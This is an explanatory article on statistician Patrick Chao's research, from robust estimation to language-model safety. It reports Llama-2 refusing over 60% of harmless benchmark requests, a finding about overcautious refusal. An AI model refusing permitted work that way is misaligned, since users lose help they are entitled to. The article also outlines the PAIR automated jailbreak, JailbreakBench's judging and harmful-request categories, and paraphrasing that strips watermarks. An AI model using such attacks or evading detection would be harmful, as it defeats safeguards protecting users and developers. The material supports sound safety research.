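# Patrick Chao: career and research on robust statistics and language model safety

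## Education, advisers and path to the doctorate

Patrick Chao is a statistician who studies how reliable statistical methods and language models are under attack. Chao earned a doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania in 2024 and later worked on model evaluations at OpenAI. Chao is best known for *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), written with Alexander Robey, Edgar Dobriban, Hamed Hassani, George Pappas and Eric Wong. The paper introduced PAIR, which uses one language model to write attacks on another. Wong's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists technical reports for which Meta and Anthropic used PAIR, and one for which Google used JailbreakBench, a benchmark that Chao built with the same colleagues and several others.

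A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to produce text, usually by predicting the next word or word fragment. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail, so that its developers can fix the failures. Adversarial robustness is a broader term for how well a method or model keeps working when someone deliberately alters its inputs. It applies to statistical estimates, such as the average of a column of numbers, as well as to chatbots, and Chao has worked on both.

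Chao earned bachelor's degrees in computer science, mathematics and statistics at the University of California, Berkeley. Chao's advisers were William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, and Horia Mania. Before finishing the doctorate, Chao was a trading intern at Jane Street and also interned at Amazon.

Few firm dates are available. The earliest is 1 July 2021, the date on a paper with Fithian that lists an email address for Chao at Wharton, Penn's business school. Chao was therefore at Penn by that summer and presumably earned the Berkeley degrees earlier. The Amazon internship almost certainly took place during the doctorate, because the resulting paper first appeared in February 2023 and lists Penn as Chao's university. Chao describes the Jane Street internship without giving a year.

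### Multiple testing with William Fithian

A geneticist looking for mutations linked to a disease may run thousands of statistical tests at once. Each test yields a p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the mutation had no effect. Among 10,000 mutations that have no effect, about 100 will have p-values below 0.01 by chance, so a fixed cutoff can fill the list of findings with false positives.

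The usual remedy is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected value of V / max(R, 1), where R is the number of results the researcher declares to be discoveries and V is the number of those that are false. The maximum prevents division by zero when there are no discoveries. At a rate of 10%, about 5 of 50 discoveries are expected to be false. This is an average over imagined repetitions of the study, so any single list may contain a higher or lower share of false discoveries.

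The standard procedure, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, applies one cutoff to every test. It doesn't use what a researcher already knows, such as how common a mutation is or whether it has been linked to related traits. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 tests in one group concern real effects, against only 10 of 1,000 in another, and that a real effect has a 60% chance of a p-value below 0.02. That cutoff yields about 300 true discoveries and 10 false ones in the first group, but about 6 true and 20 false in the second. A cutoff that is lenient in the first group and strict in the second will find more true effects for the same overall error rate.

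The difficulty is that a researcher who uses the p-values to learn where effects cluster, and then uses them again to declare discoveries, can easily end up with too many false ones. Lihua Lei and Fithian had proposed a way round this in 2018, under the name AdaPT (adaptive p-value thresholding). It hides part of the data. The analyst at first sees only the smaller of p and 1 − p, so a value of 0.01 could be a true 0.01 or a true 0.99. The analyst then proposes a cutoff that varies with the side information, and the procedure counts two things: R, the p-values below the cutoff, and A, the p-values in a mirror-image region near 1. When a test has no real effect behind it, its p-value is as likely to land in one region as in the other, which makes A a reasonable estimate of the number of false discoveries. The estimated false proportion is

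(1 + A) / R.

If that exceeds the target, the analyst tightens the cutoff, gets to see the p-values that have dropped out, and tries again.

In *AdaPT-GMM*, Chao and Fithian (2021) aimed to fix two weaknesses in this scheme. First, the numerator is never less than 1, so AdaPT at a 5% target must report at least 20 discoveries or none. A study with only three real effects would therefore report none, however strong those effects were. Second, the procedure becomes too cautious when many p-values are close to 1, because they inflate A. Such p-values can occur when the hypothesis under test covers a range ("the effect is zero or negative").

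They solved this by moving the mirror region and widening it. In one of their settings, candidate discoveries have p-values between 0 and 0.05, and the mirror runs from 0.4 to 0.9, which is ten times as wide. The mirror therefore contains about ten times as many p-values from tests with no effect as the candidate region does, so the estimate becomes (1 + A) / (10R). At a 10% target, the procedure can now report as few as one discovery, and p-values above 0.9 no longer raise the estimate.

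The "GMM" in the name stands for Gaussian mixture model, which describes the true effects as a blend of several bell curves. A small neural network sets the proportions of the blend from the side information. The analyst uses the model only as a guide to which hidden p-values to reveal next. A poor model leads to fewer discoveries, but the guarantee on the false discovery rate still holds because it comes from the masking.

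Chao and Fithian tested the method by rerunning a comparison by Keegan Korthauer and colleagues that spans 32 case studies from computational biology. AdaPT-GMM made the most discoveries in 20 of them. Because nobody knows which discoveries in real data are true, this count is fair only among methods that stay within their target error rate, so Chao and Fithian left out three methods that had exceeded it in simulations. But on a second collection of data sets, AdaPT-GMM did about as well as the original AdaPT and another method, AdaFDR.

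A more serious limit is that the guarantee requires independent p-values. Chao and Fithian call this assumption unrealistic in many of the most common applications, including genetic association and brain-imaging studies, though most competing methods also need it. In *Introduction to AdaPTGMM Package*, Chao demonstrates the accompanying software on 3,000 simulated tests.

Given Fithian's place at Berkeley, the project may well have begun there and ended after Chao's move to Penn.

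### Causal questions at Amazon

During the Amazon internship, Chao moved from finding effects to predicting what happens when someone intervenes. Chao wrote *Modeling Causal Mechanisms with Diffusion Models for Interventional and Counterfactual Queries* (2023) with Patrick Blöbaum, Sapan Patel and Shiva Prasad Kasiviswanathan, all of Amazon. The paper assumes that the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, is already known. The task is to learn from observed data how each variable depends on its direct causes and on a noise term that represents all other influences.

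Such a model can be used to answer interventional questions about a population, such as what would happen to blood pressure if everyone took a given dose. It can also be used to answer counterfactual questions about one case, such as what a particular patient's blood pressure would have been at a different dose.

The second kind takes three steps. Suppose Y = 2X + U, where U is the noise, and a patient has X = 1 and Y = 5. The first step is to recover the noise, U = 3. The second is to set X to a new value, such as 2. The third is to recompute Y with the same noise, which gives 7. In practice, the equation is unknown and the noise is never observed.

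Diffusion models provide a substitute for both. Many image generators use these models. Training adds random noise to data in small steps and teaches a neural network to remove it. Chao and colleagues used a deterministic variant that maps each observation to exactly one noise-like code and each code back to one value. They fitted a separate model for each variable that has causes in the graph, with the values of those causes as extra input.

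To answer an interventional question, the procedure fixes the chosen variable, draws random codes for the others, and decodes them in causal order so that the change affects the variables downstream. For a counterfactual, it encodes the observed case, changes the chosen variable, and decodes each downstream variable from its original code and the new values of its causes. The remaining variables keep their observed values.

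The paper also proves that this works for a single numerical variable if the code is statistically independent of the variable's causes, the true relationship rises steadily with the noise, and the encoding is smooth and reversible. Under these conditions, the code carries the same information as the true noise, and if encoding and decoding reproduce the data to within some error τ, the counterfactual is off by at most τ. This bound is useful because researchers can measure the reconstruction error but normally cannot observe the true counterfactual. For variables with several dimensions, the theorem needs a further condition that Chao and colleagues describe as highly restrictive and difficult to verify.

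Simulated data allowed a direct check because the true answers are known. The main experiments used two ten-variable graphs, one shaped like a ladder and one random, with 5,000 training samples and 20 repetitions. The competing methods were a regression method that assumes the noise is added, and two earlier neural approaches, VACA and CAREFL. The table gives the average squared error on counterfactual questions, multiplied by 100.

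| Graph and role of noise | Diffusion | Regression | VACA | CAREFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder, noise added on | 3.42 | 10.65 | 41.03 | 17.46 |
| Ladder, noise enters freely | 4.28 | 10.71 | 27.42 | 22.26 |
| Random, noise added on | 9.51 | 23.68 | 82.10 | 52.57 |
| Random, noise enters freely | 20.13 | 44.76 | 124.82 | 54.29 |

The diffusion approach had the lowest average error in every row, roughly a third to a half of the regression method's. The ladder results are more reliable than those on the random graph, where the error varied so much between repetitions that its standard deviation exceeded its average. On interventional questions, which are easier, the diffusion approach was only slightly more accurate than regression.

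The method's advantage shrank further on real data. Using brain scans from 14 epilepsy patients who had received electrical stimulation, Chao and colleagues predicted activity in one brain region from activity in another. Their method had a mean absolute error of 0.578, compared with 0.600 for CAREFL and 0.604 for a linear model. They attributed the small gap to the data being close to linear and to having only one observed outcome per patient, which leaves much error that no method could remove.

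All of this, like the related methods, depends on the assumption that there are no hidden confounders, meaning unmeasured factors that influence two or more of the variables at once. That assumption is often the hardest part to defend outside a simulation.

### The doctorate at Penn

Chao began working on attack and defence during the doctorate at Penn. Neither of the earlier projects involved an adversary. AdaPT-GMM is robust in the sense that its guarantee holds even when its model is wrong, and the Amazon paper is about prediction under deliberate change that isn't meant to cause harm.

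Chao's doctoral adviser was Edgar Dobriban, an associate professor of statistics and data science at Wharton with a secondary appointment in computer science. Dobriban lists uncertainty quantification, AI safety and robustness among the group's interests.

Chao's other co-authors at Penn were not his advisers. One of them, Wong, has been an assistant professor there since 2022 and works on reliable machine learning. He earlier developed defences with a mathematical guarantee against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err. Wong's list of supervised theses does not include Chao's.

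Robey was a fellow doctoral student, in electrical and systems engineering. According to a University of Pennsylvania talk notice, Robey worked on real-world robustness problems in machine learning, and the results included new jailbreak attacks and defences. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), Robey's dissertation, brought that work together.

Hassani and Pappas wrote SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, with Robey and Wong. Hassani also shares a grant with Wong on trustworthy machine-generated information and co-advises one of Wong's doctoral students. Pappas also co-wrote both of the jailbreak papers that established Chao's reputation.

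Penn's repository lists *Adversarial Robustness for Estimation and Alignment* as a 2024 dissertation for a PhD in statistics and data science. The entry does not name the author, so attributing it to Chao is an inference, but a safe one, because the abstract moves from statistical estimation under altered data to jailbreaks and JailbreakBench, in the same order as Chao's papers. Chao's personal web page, as stored in December 2025, still described Chao as a "final-year Statistics Ph.D. student", probably because nobody had updated it since the degree.

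## From robust statistics to language models

The abstract of *Adversarial Robustness for Estimation and Alignment* also suggests that Chao is the author. It mentions attacks on text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions, and this fits a 2023 paper on adversarial prompts that Chao wrote with Wong and two others.

### Small shifts and wild outliers

The first half of the dissertation matches *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023), which Chao wrote with Dobriban. The paper is about distribution shift, a difference between the data a method is given and the data it is meant to describe. For example, a scale that reads slightly high shifts every weight in the data.

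Chao and Dobriban measured the size of a shift by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. Their 2023 results use a version that squares the distances before averaging them and takes the square root at the end:

W₂(P, Q) = min √E[(X − X′)²]

Here X follows the original distribution P, X′ follows the altered distribution Q, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing the two.

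Because the adversary's limit is on the average squared distance that points move, long moves count disproportionately. In a sample of 100 points, moving one point by 1 gives an average squared distance of 0.01, and so does moving every point by 0.1 in the same direction. But moving the single point changes the sample's average by only 0.01, while moving all of them changes it by 0.1. An adversary who wants to distort the average should therefore move every point a little.

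Much of robust statistics starts from a different threat, which Peter Huber described in the 1960s. In his model, the adversary replaces a small fraction of the observations with arbitrary values. Suppose 100 measurements lie near 10 and a typist enters one as 1,000. The mean jumps to about 20, but the median, the middle value, hardly moves. Experience with such outliers explains why "folk wisdom", as Chao calls it, favours something like the median when the data have shifted.

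Chao and Dobriban compared the two using minimax risk. An estimator's worst-case risk is its largest expected squared error over all true values and permitted shifts. The minimax risk is the smallest worst-case risk that any estimator can achieve, and an estimator that achieves it is minimax optimal.

### Why the mean holds up

If an adversary adds 0.1 to each of 100 independent measurements that are normally distributed around an unknown true value with standard deviation 1, the mean's expected squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.02. The mean's variance is 1/100 = 0.01, and the shift adds 0.1² = 0.01. The median also moves by 0.1, and for normal data its variance is larger than the mean's by a factor of about π/2, or roughly 0.016, so its expected squared error is about 0.026.

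Chao and Dobriban prove a general result that covers both. It applies to any estimator that is correct on average and that moves by the same amount as the data when every point moves together. After a shift of size ε, its expected squared error is ε² plus its ordinary variance. The median resists outliers because it ignores how far away the extreme points are. That resistance doesn't help when all the points move together, because the middle one moves with them. The median still has the disadvantage of being less precise on normally distributed data.

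With 10,000 measurements, the mean's error is still about 0.0101, and the median's is about 0.0102. More data cannot remove the shift. Measurements centred on 0 and measurements centred on 0.2 can both end up centred on 0.1 after a shift of 0.1. Someone who sees only the shifted data cannot tell which centre was the original, so any estimate will be off by at least 0.1 in one of the two cases.

An adversary might do more than add a constant. Chao and Dobriban also considered one who alters each measurement independently, by an amount that can depend on its value, and one who sees the whole sample and coordinates the changes. They found the exact minimax risk in each case and showed that the sample mean attains it, however large the shift. For a single unknown number, with standard deviation σ and n measurements, the formulas are:

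- constant shift: ε² + σ²/n
- independent changes: ε² + σ²/(n − 1) if ε is greater than σ/(n − 1), and (ε + σ)²/n otherwise
- coordinated changes: (ε + σ/√n)²

The table applies them to the example, with σ = 1 and ε = 0.1.

| Measurements | No shift | Constant shift | Independent changes | Coordinated changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 | 0.0201 | 0.0400 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 | 0.0121 |

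The coordinated adversary does the most damage by pushing every point in the direction of the sample mean's existing error. With 100 measurements and a budget of 0.1, this doubles the error. A mean that was 0.08 too high becomes 0.16 too high, and the expected squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.04. No attack within the budget can do more damage, because the mean cannot move further than the points do in root-mean-square terms. The mean's root-mean-square error is therefore at most 0.2, with 0.1 from sampling and 0.1 from the attack.

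An adversary who alters points independently can either stretch the data away from the true value, which makes the mean noisier, or push all the points the same way, which makes the mean biased. Stretching is better for very small budgets. In the example, the better tactic changes at a budget of about 0.01, and at 0.1 nearly all of the budget goes into pushing the points the same way.

The median can do far worse than the mean against this adversary. In a large normal sample, about one point in six lies between just below the true value and 0.4 above it. Suppose the adversary moves all of these points to 0.4 above the true value. The average squared movement is just under 0.01, so the attack is within the budget of 0.1. The median ends up 0.4 too high, while the mean rises by less than 0.04. This happens because the median depends heavily on the few points near the middle, and the adversary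 can use its whole budget to move them.

Liu and Loh, and Zhu and colleagues, had earlier established how quickly the best achievable error under Wasserstein shifts changes with the sample size and the size of the shift, but only up to constant factors. The exact values distinguish the mean from the median under a constant shift, which the earlier results could not do because the variance of both estimators shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

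The result assumes that the measurements are independent, that their variance is bounded and that squared error is the measure of interest. It also describes the worst case over distributions of many shapes, and the normal distribution is among the hardest. Another estimator may be better for data with a known shape. If the 100 measurements follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the median's error under the constant shift is roughly 0.015, against 0.02 for the mean. Real data can also contain both small shifts and gross errors, and the mean has no protection against gross errors such as the typist's entry of 1,000.

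### Regression, uniform data and densities

Least squares, the standard way to fit a linear model, is as robust as the mean. It chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed outcomes. In Chao and Dobriban's setting, the explanatory variables are fixed and the adversary can alter only the outcomes. They assume that the true relationship is linear and that the noise has mean zero, has the same variance σ² for every outcome and is uncorrelated between outcomes.

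Under these assumptions, least squares is exactly minimax optimal for prediction. With p coefficients and n outcomes, its worst-case average squared prediction error is

(ε + σ√(p/n))².

With 5 coefficients, 100 outcomes, σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the error roughly doubles, from 0.05 to about 0.105. The worst attack resembles the coordinated attack on the mean in that the adversary moves the outcomes further in the direction of the existing errors in the fitted predictions.

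The guarantee is weaker for estimating the coefficients themselves, such as how much each extra year of schooling adds to income. Chao and Dobriban show only that the worst-case squared error of least squares is within a factor of four of the best possible. The error can also be large in absolute terms when two explanatory variables nearly duplicate each other, because a small shift in the outcomes can then move their coefficients far in opposite directions while barely changing the predictions.

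A standard estimator can be optimal under one kind of shift but not another. Suppose the data are spread evenly over an interval of length 1 and the goal is to find its centre. Without a shift, the best estimate is the midpoint between the smallest and largest observations. With 100 observations, its expected squared error is about 0.00005, compared with 0.0008 for the mean. This midpoint remains optimal if every point moves by the same amount. But it depends on just two observations, so an adversary who can coordinate changes can use the whole budget to move those two.

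Chao and Dobriban therefore propose switching to the mean once the possible shift exceeds a threshold that falls roughly as 1/n. For 100 observations, by their bounds, the mean is better above a shift of about 0.0024. They don't know the best estimator for the middle range. At a shift of 0.01 with independent changes, for example, their bounds put the minimax risk between about 0.0003 and 0.0015. They conjecture that it would be better to discard some extreme observations and take the midpoint of the smallest and largest that remain.

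The last problem is density estimation, which means estimating how common values near a given point are without assuming a particular shape for the distribution. A kernel density estimator does this by counting nearby observations and giving more weight to closer ones. Its bandwidth sets the width of the neighbourhood. A wider neighbourhood makes the estimate less sensitive to points that have moved slightly, but it also blurs real detail.

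In their 2023 analysis, Chao and Dobriban assume that both the original and the altered densities are smooth and that the adversary alters points independently. For a density whose slope has no sudden changes, the expected squared error normally shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/5), where n is the number of observations. They show that this rate still holds for shifts of size up to about n^(−4/5), which is 0.0006 for 10,000 observations, ignoring constant factors. For larger shifts of size ε, they could show only that the minimax risk grows at least as fast as ε^(8/5) and at most in proportion to ε. They suspected that the upper bound was correct.

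A revised version of the paper gives the optimal rate in any number of dimensions. Kernel density estimation achieves this rate, though sometimes with a wider bandwidth than usual. The revision also covers other ways of measuring distance and concludes that classical estimators "may be nearly optimally robust" under this kind of shift.

### The move to language models

Chao was already working on attacks against AI models before the Wasserstein paper came out in August 2023. Wong lists *Adversarial Prompting for Black Box Foundation Models* (2023), by Natalie Maus, Chao, Wong and Jacob Gardner, and connects it with a keynote at that year's Deep Learning Security and Privacy Workshop. Foundation models are large models trained on broad data and used for many tasks, and a "black box" attacker can send inputs and read outputs but cannot look inside the model. The workshop accompanies a security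 conference normally held in May, so the two lines of research almost certainly overlapped.

The paper on PAIR followed in October. Its six authors included Dobriban and the colleagues who worked on jailbreaks. Wharton lists it under Chao's name with the date 24 October 2023. The six presented it at a workshop on the robustness of foundation models at NeurIPS 2023, a large machine-learning conference. It formally appeared in 2025 at SaTML, a machine-learning conference focused on security.

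Chao and colleagues found that an automated attack with only black-box access could often jailbreak a language model in fewer than 20 queries, far fewer than earlier attacks needed. They tested models from 2023, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and PaLM. The success rates apply to those models and their safeguards, which developers have since replaced.

Chao's web page mentions a broad interest in making language models "smarter and safer" but doesn't explain the change of subject. The dissertation's abstract comes closest to an explanation. It cites the growing influence and competence of machine-learning models, and growing interest in making them robust and in line with human intentions, but doesn't describe how Chao came to work on them.

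Robey gave more specific reasons in a Penn Engineering article, citing the rapid spread of language models over the previous year and a widely publicised attack that added nonsensical strings of characters to a prompt. Robey said no one had yet shown an algorithm that could stop the attack, and proposed SmoothLLM to do so. These are a collaborator's reasons, but Chao was at the same university and faced the same events.

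Robey's research also moved from older robustness problems to language models. His dissertation starts with altered images and models that must work on unfamiliar data, such as medical scans from new sources, and ends with jailbreaks. He and Chao were students in different departments, but they made this move at about the same time. The most likely explanation for Chao's move is therefore a combination of new targets and new colleagues, such as Wong, though this is an inference from the dates and author lists.

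Both halves of the dissertation concern how much damage an adversary can do. In the estimation problems, Chao and Dobriban could set a numerical limit on the adversary and prove what happens under every attack within it. No comparable limit exists for someone typing to a chatbot, because a prompt can change completely in wording while asking for the same thing, and harm has no natural unit like squared error. Researchers instead try attacks and count how many succeed, which can prove that a weakness exists but cannot rule out that an untried attack would work. The count also depends on who judges an answer to be harmful and which requests the researchers try, choices that Chao and colleagues later standardised in JailbreakBench.

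## Safety benchmark, watermarking and protection for outside testers

In 2023, researchers measured how often jailbreaks worked in different ways. Some had people read the model's answers, some searched the answers for set phrases, and some had another language model judge them. They also tested different requests, and many lists of requests contained duplicates or items that no model could fulfil. Some researchers kept their prompts or code private, so others could not repeat their tests. If one paper reported a success rate of 80% and another 50%, readers could not tell whether the first attack was stronger or had been judged by a looser standard.

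In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) tried to remove these differences by standardizing the requests, the test conditions and the judge (the person, rule or model that decides whether an answer counts as harmful).

### A common test for jailbreaks

The benchmark has 100 harmful requests, ten in each of ten categories such as malware, fraud and privacy. The categories follow OpenAI's usage policies. Chao and colleagues wrote 55 of the requests and took the rest from earlier collections.

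Each harmful request has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For example, one harmful request asks for a business model for a fake charity, and its counterpart asks about businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. The benchmark includes these counterparts because a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score but be useless. With no added defence, Vicuna refused 9% of the harmless requests and Llama-2 refused more than 60%. The benchmark flags a model or defence only if it refuses more than 90% of them, which is a lenient limit.

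The benchmark tests Vicuna, Llama-2 and date-stamped releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model gets fixed background instructions and always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). By default, it stops after 150 tokens, roughly 110 words. A public leaderboard lists each attack's success rate, the average number of queries it needed and the kind of access to the model it assumed.

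These rules work best for models that anyone can download. Running such a model on a cloud service instead of a local machine changed attack success rates by at most three percentage points. OpenAI, however, could change its models at any time. One older attack had succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5, but its success rate on the GPT models fell to about 5% after the benchmark's release, probably because OpenAI had patched them.

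### Choosing the judge

To choose an automated judge, Chao and colleagues collected 200 jailbreak prompts with the models' answers, and three experts labelled each pair. The experts agreed about 95% of the time and settled the rest by majority vote. The team added 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, then compared six judges with the human labels. A false positive is a harmless answer that the judge counts as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful answer that it counts as harmless.

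| Judge | Agreement | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-matching rule | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench's model | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

The percentages imply that 110 of the 300 examples were harmful, and that Llama-3-70B agreed with the experts on 272 examples and GPT-4 on 271. The team chose Llama-3-70B mainly because anyone can download it and keep using the same version.

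False positives can distort a success rate badly. If an attack truly succeeds on a share s of requests, the measured rate is

s × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − s) × false positive rate.

If an attack succeeds on 20 of 100 requests, then at the error rates in the table, the text-matching rule would correctly count about 18 successes and wrongly count 51 of the 80 failures as successes, for a measured rate of about 70%. Using Llama-3-70B instead would give about 28%. For a second attack that succeeds on 40 requests, the measured rates would be 75% with the rule and 45% with Llama-3-70B, so the rule would make the second attack look only slightly better even though it succeeds twice as often.

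A judge's error rate also depends on the answers it grades. PAIR scored 0% against Llama-2, although a false positive rate of 11.6% would have produced about 12 apparent successes. The judge evidently makes few mistakes on plain refusals and more on borderline answers. Of the 200 jailbreak prompts in the judge test, 160 came from attacks on Vicuna, so the 90.7% may not carry over to newer models that write differently.

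Souly and colleagues had argued earlier in 2024 that existing judges performed poorly and proposed more detailed grading. JailbreakBench's judge still gives a yes-or-no verdict. Its instructions require a response to contain specific harmful details, which rules out empty agreement, but a crude answer counts the same as an expert one.

The benchmark also has only 100 requests. At that size, a success rate near 70% has a standard error of almost five points, so PAIR's 69% on Vicuna and 71% on GPT-3.5 are indistinguishable. The benchmark covers only text, and it doesn't let attackers change the background instructions or write the start of the model's answer. It is a good way to compare attacks on the same older models, but a low attack success rate on it is weak evidence that a current model is safe.

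### A watermark that tolerates editing

Chao also worked on watermarking, in which a developer places a statistical signal in generated text so that someone can later detect its origin. In *Watermarking Language Models with Error Correcting Codes* (2024), Chao, Yan Sun (New Jersey Institute of Technology), Dobriban and Hassani designed a watermark meant to survive editing.

At each step, a language model gives every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary a probability and draws one. The watermarking method assigns each token a unique string of bits, and 17 bits are enough for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Drawing a token then amounts to drawing 17 bits in a row, each with a probability that depends on the text and bits before it.

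The method next computes a target for those bits. In the main version, it takes five bits from the previous token and flips some of them according to a secret key. An error-correcting code then expands this five-bit message to 12 bits, so that a detector can often recover the message even if some of the 12 are wrong. The simplest such code repeats each bit three times, so a 1 becomes 111, and a receiver who gets 101 reads it as 1 because most of the bits are 1s. Chao and colleagues used a more efficient type called a low-density parity-check code.

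The model then draws the first 12 bits of the new token in a way that favours the target. Suppose the next bit has a 70% chance of being 1. If the target is 1, the method always picks 1. If the target is 0, it picks 1 only 40% of the time. Targets of 0 and 1 are equally likely, so the overall chance of a 1 is still 70%, but the bit now matches its target 80% of the time. In general, if the probability of a 1 is q, the chance of a match is

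1 − |1/2 − q|.

When the model is certain of the next bit, this is only 50%, the same as for text with no watermark.

The detector needs the key, the code and the table that converts tokens to bits, but not the prompt or the model. For each pair of neighbouring tokens, it computes the message from the first, decodes the second and counts how many of the five bits agree. A text of 150 tokens has 149 pairs, which gives 745 comparisons. Text without a watermark should match on about 372 of them and exceed 437 only about once in a million times, the false alarm rate that Chao and colleagues set for their main tests. They found false alarms about as often as expected in 1,000 texts without a watermark, but that sample is too small to confirm a rate of one in a million.

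### Guarantees and measured robustness

Chao and colleagues prove that the watermark doesn't change the probabilities of each new token, given the text before it. The guarantee doesn't extend to a whole text, because the same previous token always produces the same target, so repetitive writing can develop a pattern.

They also show how detection depends on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the model's choices are. Let h be the average entropy per bit, which ranges from 0 (the model is certain) to 1 (every bit is a coin toss). The expected share of bits that miss their target is between (1 − h)/2 and √(1 − h²)/2, or 5% to 22% at h = 0.9 and 25% to 43% at h = 0.5.

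Another theorem gives a lower bound on the chance of recovering the whole message if the code can correct enough errors. The bound is of little use for the short code in the experiments, because a linear code that turns five bits into 12 is guaranteed to correct only one wrong bit. The evidence for the method therefore comes from its measured performance. A decoder that estimates which bits are likely to be wrong detected the watermark in 80% of 150-token texts, compared with 48% for exact decoding.

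The main experiments used Llama-3-8B, with ten writing prompts and 100 texts per prompt at each length. The table gives the percentage of 150-token texts detected at the one-in-a-million threshold. The word-list method, by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, makes some tokens more likely than the model would. The fixed-position method, by Christ and Gunn, also uses an error-correcting code but makes the signal depend on each token's position in the text.

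| Change to the text | New watermark | Word-list method | Fixed-position method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4 | 85.8 | 75.7 |
| Replace 20% of tokens | 59.0 | 49.8 | 41.5 |
| Delete 20% of tokens | 67.9 | 64.2 | 0.0 |
| Translate to Russian and back | 48.6 | 35.5 | 0.8 |
| Paraphrase with the same model | 37.6 | 31.9 | 15.8 |
| Delete 50% of tokens | 18.4 | 10.5 | 0.0 |
| Paraphrase with GPT-4o | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

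Deletion defeats the fixed-position method because it shifts every later token out of place. The new watermark needs only intact pairs of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a fifth of the tokens leaves about 80% of the remaining neighbouring pairs intact. Replacing a fifth leaves only about 64% intact, because both tokens in a pair must be unchanged, which helps explain why replacement does more damage.

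Short texts are much harder. At 30 tokens, the new watermark detected 34% of unedited texts, although the word-list method detected only 15%.

The results were weakest in the conditions closest to ordinary chatbot use. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, produce more predictable text, which leaves less room for a signal. On the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, the new watermark detected only 39% of 150-token texts, even at a much looser threshold of one false alarm in 100. The word-list method detected 53% but noticeably reduced text quality. Anyone with a strong paraphrasing model could remove nearly all of the signal.

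Chao and colleagues left attacks designed specifically against the watermark outside the paper's scope. Yet in JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues say that a proper test of a defence needs attacks tailored to it. By that standard, the watermark's robustness to a determined opponent is unknown, although its robustness to accidental or casual editing is well supported.

### The case for a safe harbor

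Jailbreak research often requires breaking a company's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their systems in good faith under stated rules. The proposal is the clearest policy position under Chao's name, and Chao features it on a personal web page. Chao endorsed it as one of 23 authors, including Robey, so it is unclear which of its ideas were Chao's.

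Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended during public-interest work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing works. Other researchers avoided sensitive topics or delayed publication because they feared losing access. This evidence comes largely from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. They acknowledge that the sample is skewed because it omits people who were deterred by the risks from doing such research at all.

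Several companies had already promised to protect people who looked for conventional security flaws, such as those allowing unauthorised access to accounts. Those promises generally did not cover testing for jailbreaks or harmful output, and Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith.

One of the proposal's two parts is a legal commitment by a company not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules. The company would treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law, and would make no claim under the US law against bypassing copyright protections. It would also waive conflicting terms of service and, if someone else sued, make known that the researcher had acted in good faith. The commitment would not protect researchers from criminal prosecution, so the authors also ask governments for clear guidance.

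Under the technical commitment, a company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise the accounts of good-faith researchers, let suspended researchers appeal through a transparent process and reinstate those it had wrongly suspended. It would also run an access programme with independent review and could not reject research because the findings might hurt its interests. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, respect privacy, avoid damaging systems and usually keep details confidential for up to 90 days.

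The main argument for protecting outside testers is that they are independent. A company that selects its own testers can favour friendly ones, and an internal team may miss problems that affect users unlike its members. Outside researchers had already found many weaknesses in released models, including the one that PAIR exposed.

Longpre and colleagues argue that protection would depend on people's conduct, so malicious users could not get it just by claiming to be researchers. Anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose protection, and companies would still have to prevent misuse.

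This answer is convincing for lawsuits, because a court can examine someone's conduct afterwards. It is less convincing for account bans, which are useful to a company partly because they stop harm before anyone has established intent. The authors recognise that telling researchers from attackers is the hard part, and suggest that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse of the access they grant. That would reduce the risk, but as they also note, a company could still choose only a few partners or leave out its critics.

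Chao and colleagues shared their JailbreakBench results with leading AI companies before publication. They argued that releasing attacks would help developers train safer models and give malicious users little that was not already public.

### What companies adopted

Before the proposal was published, OpenAI saw an early draft and extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear.

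Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, but its comparison of company practices came from the 2024 paper, so it is not new evidence. A month later, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) took a more practical approach. It included legal wording that companies could copy and a standard report form, and it proposed a centre to pass reports to every affected developer.

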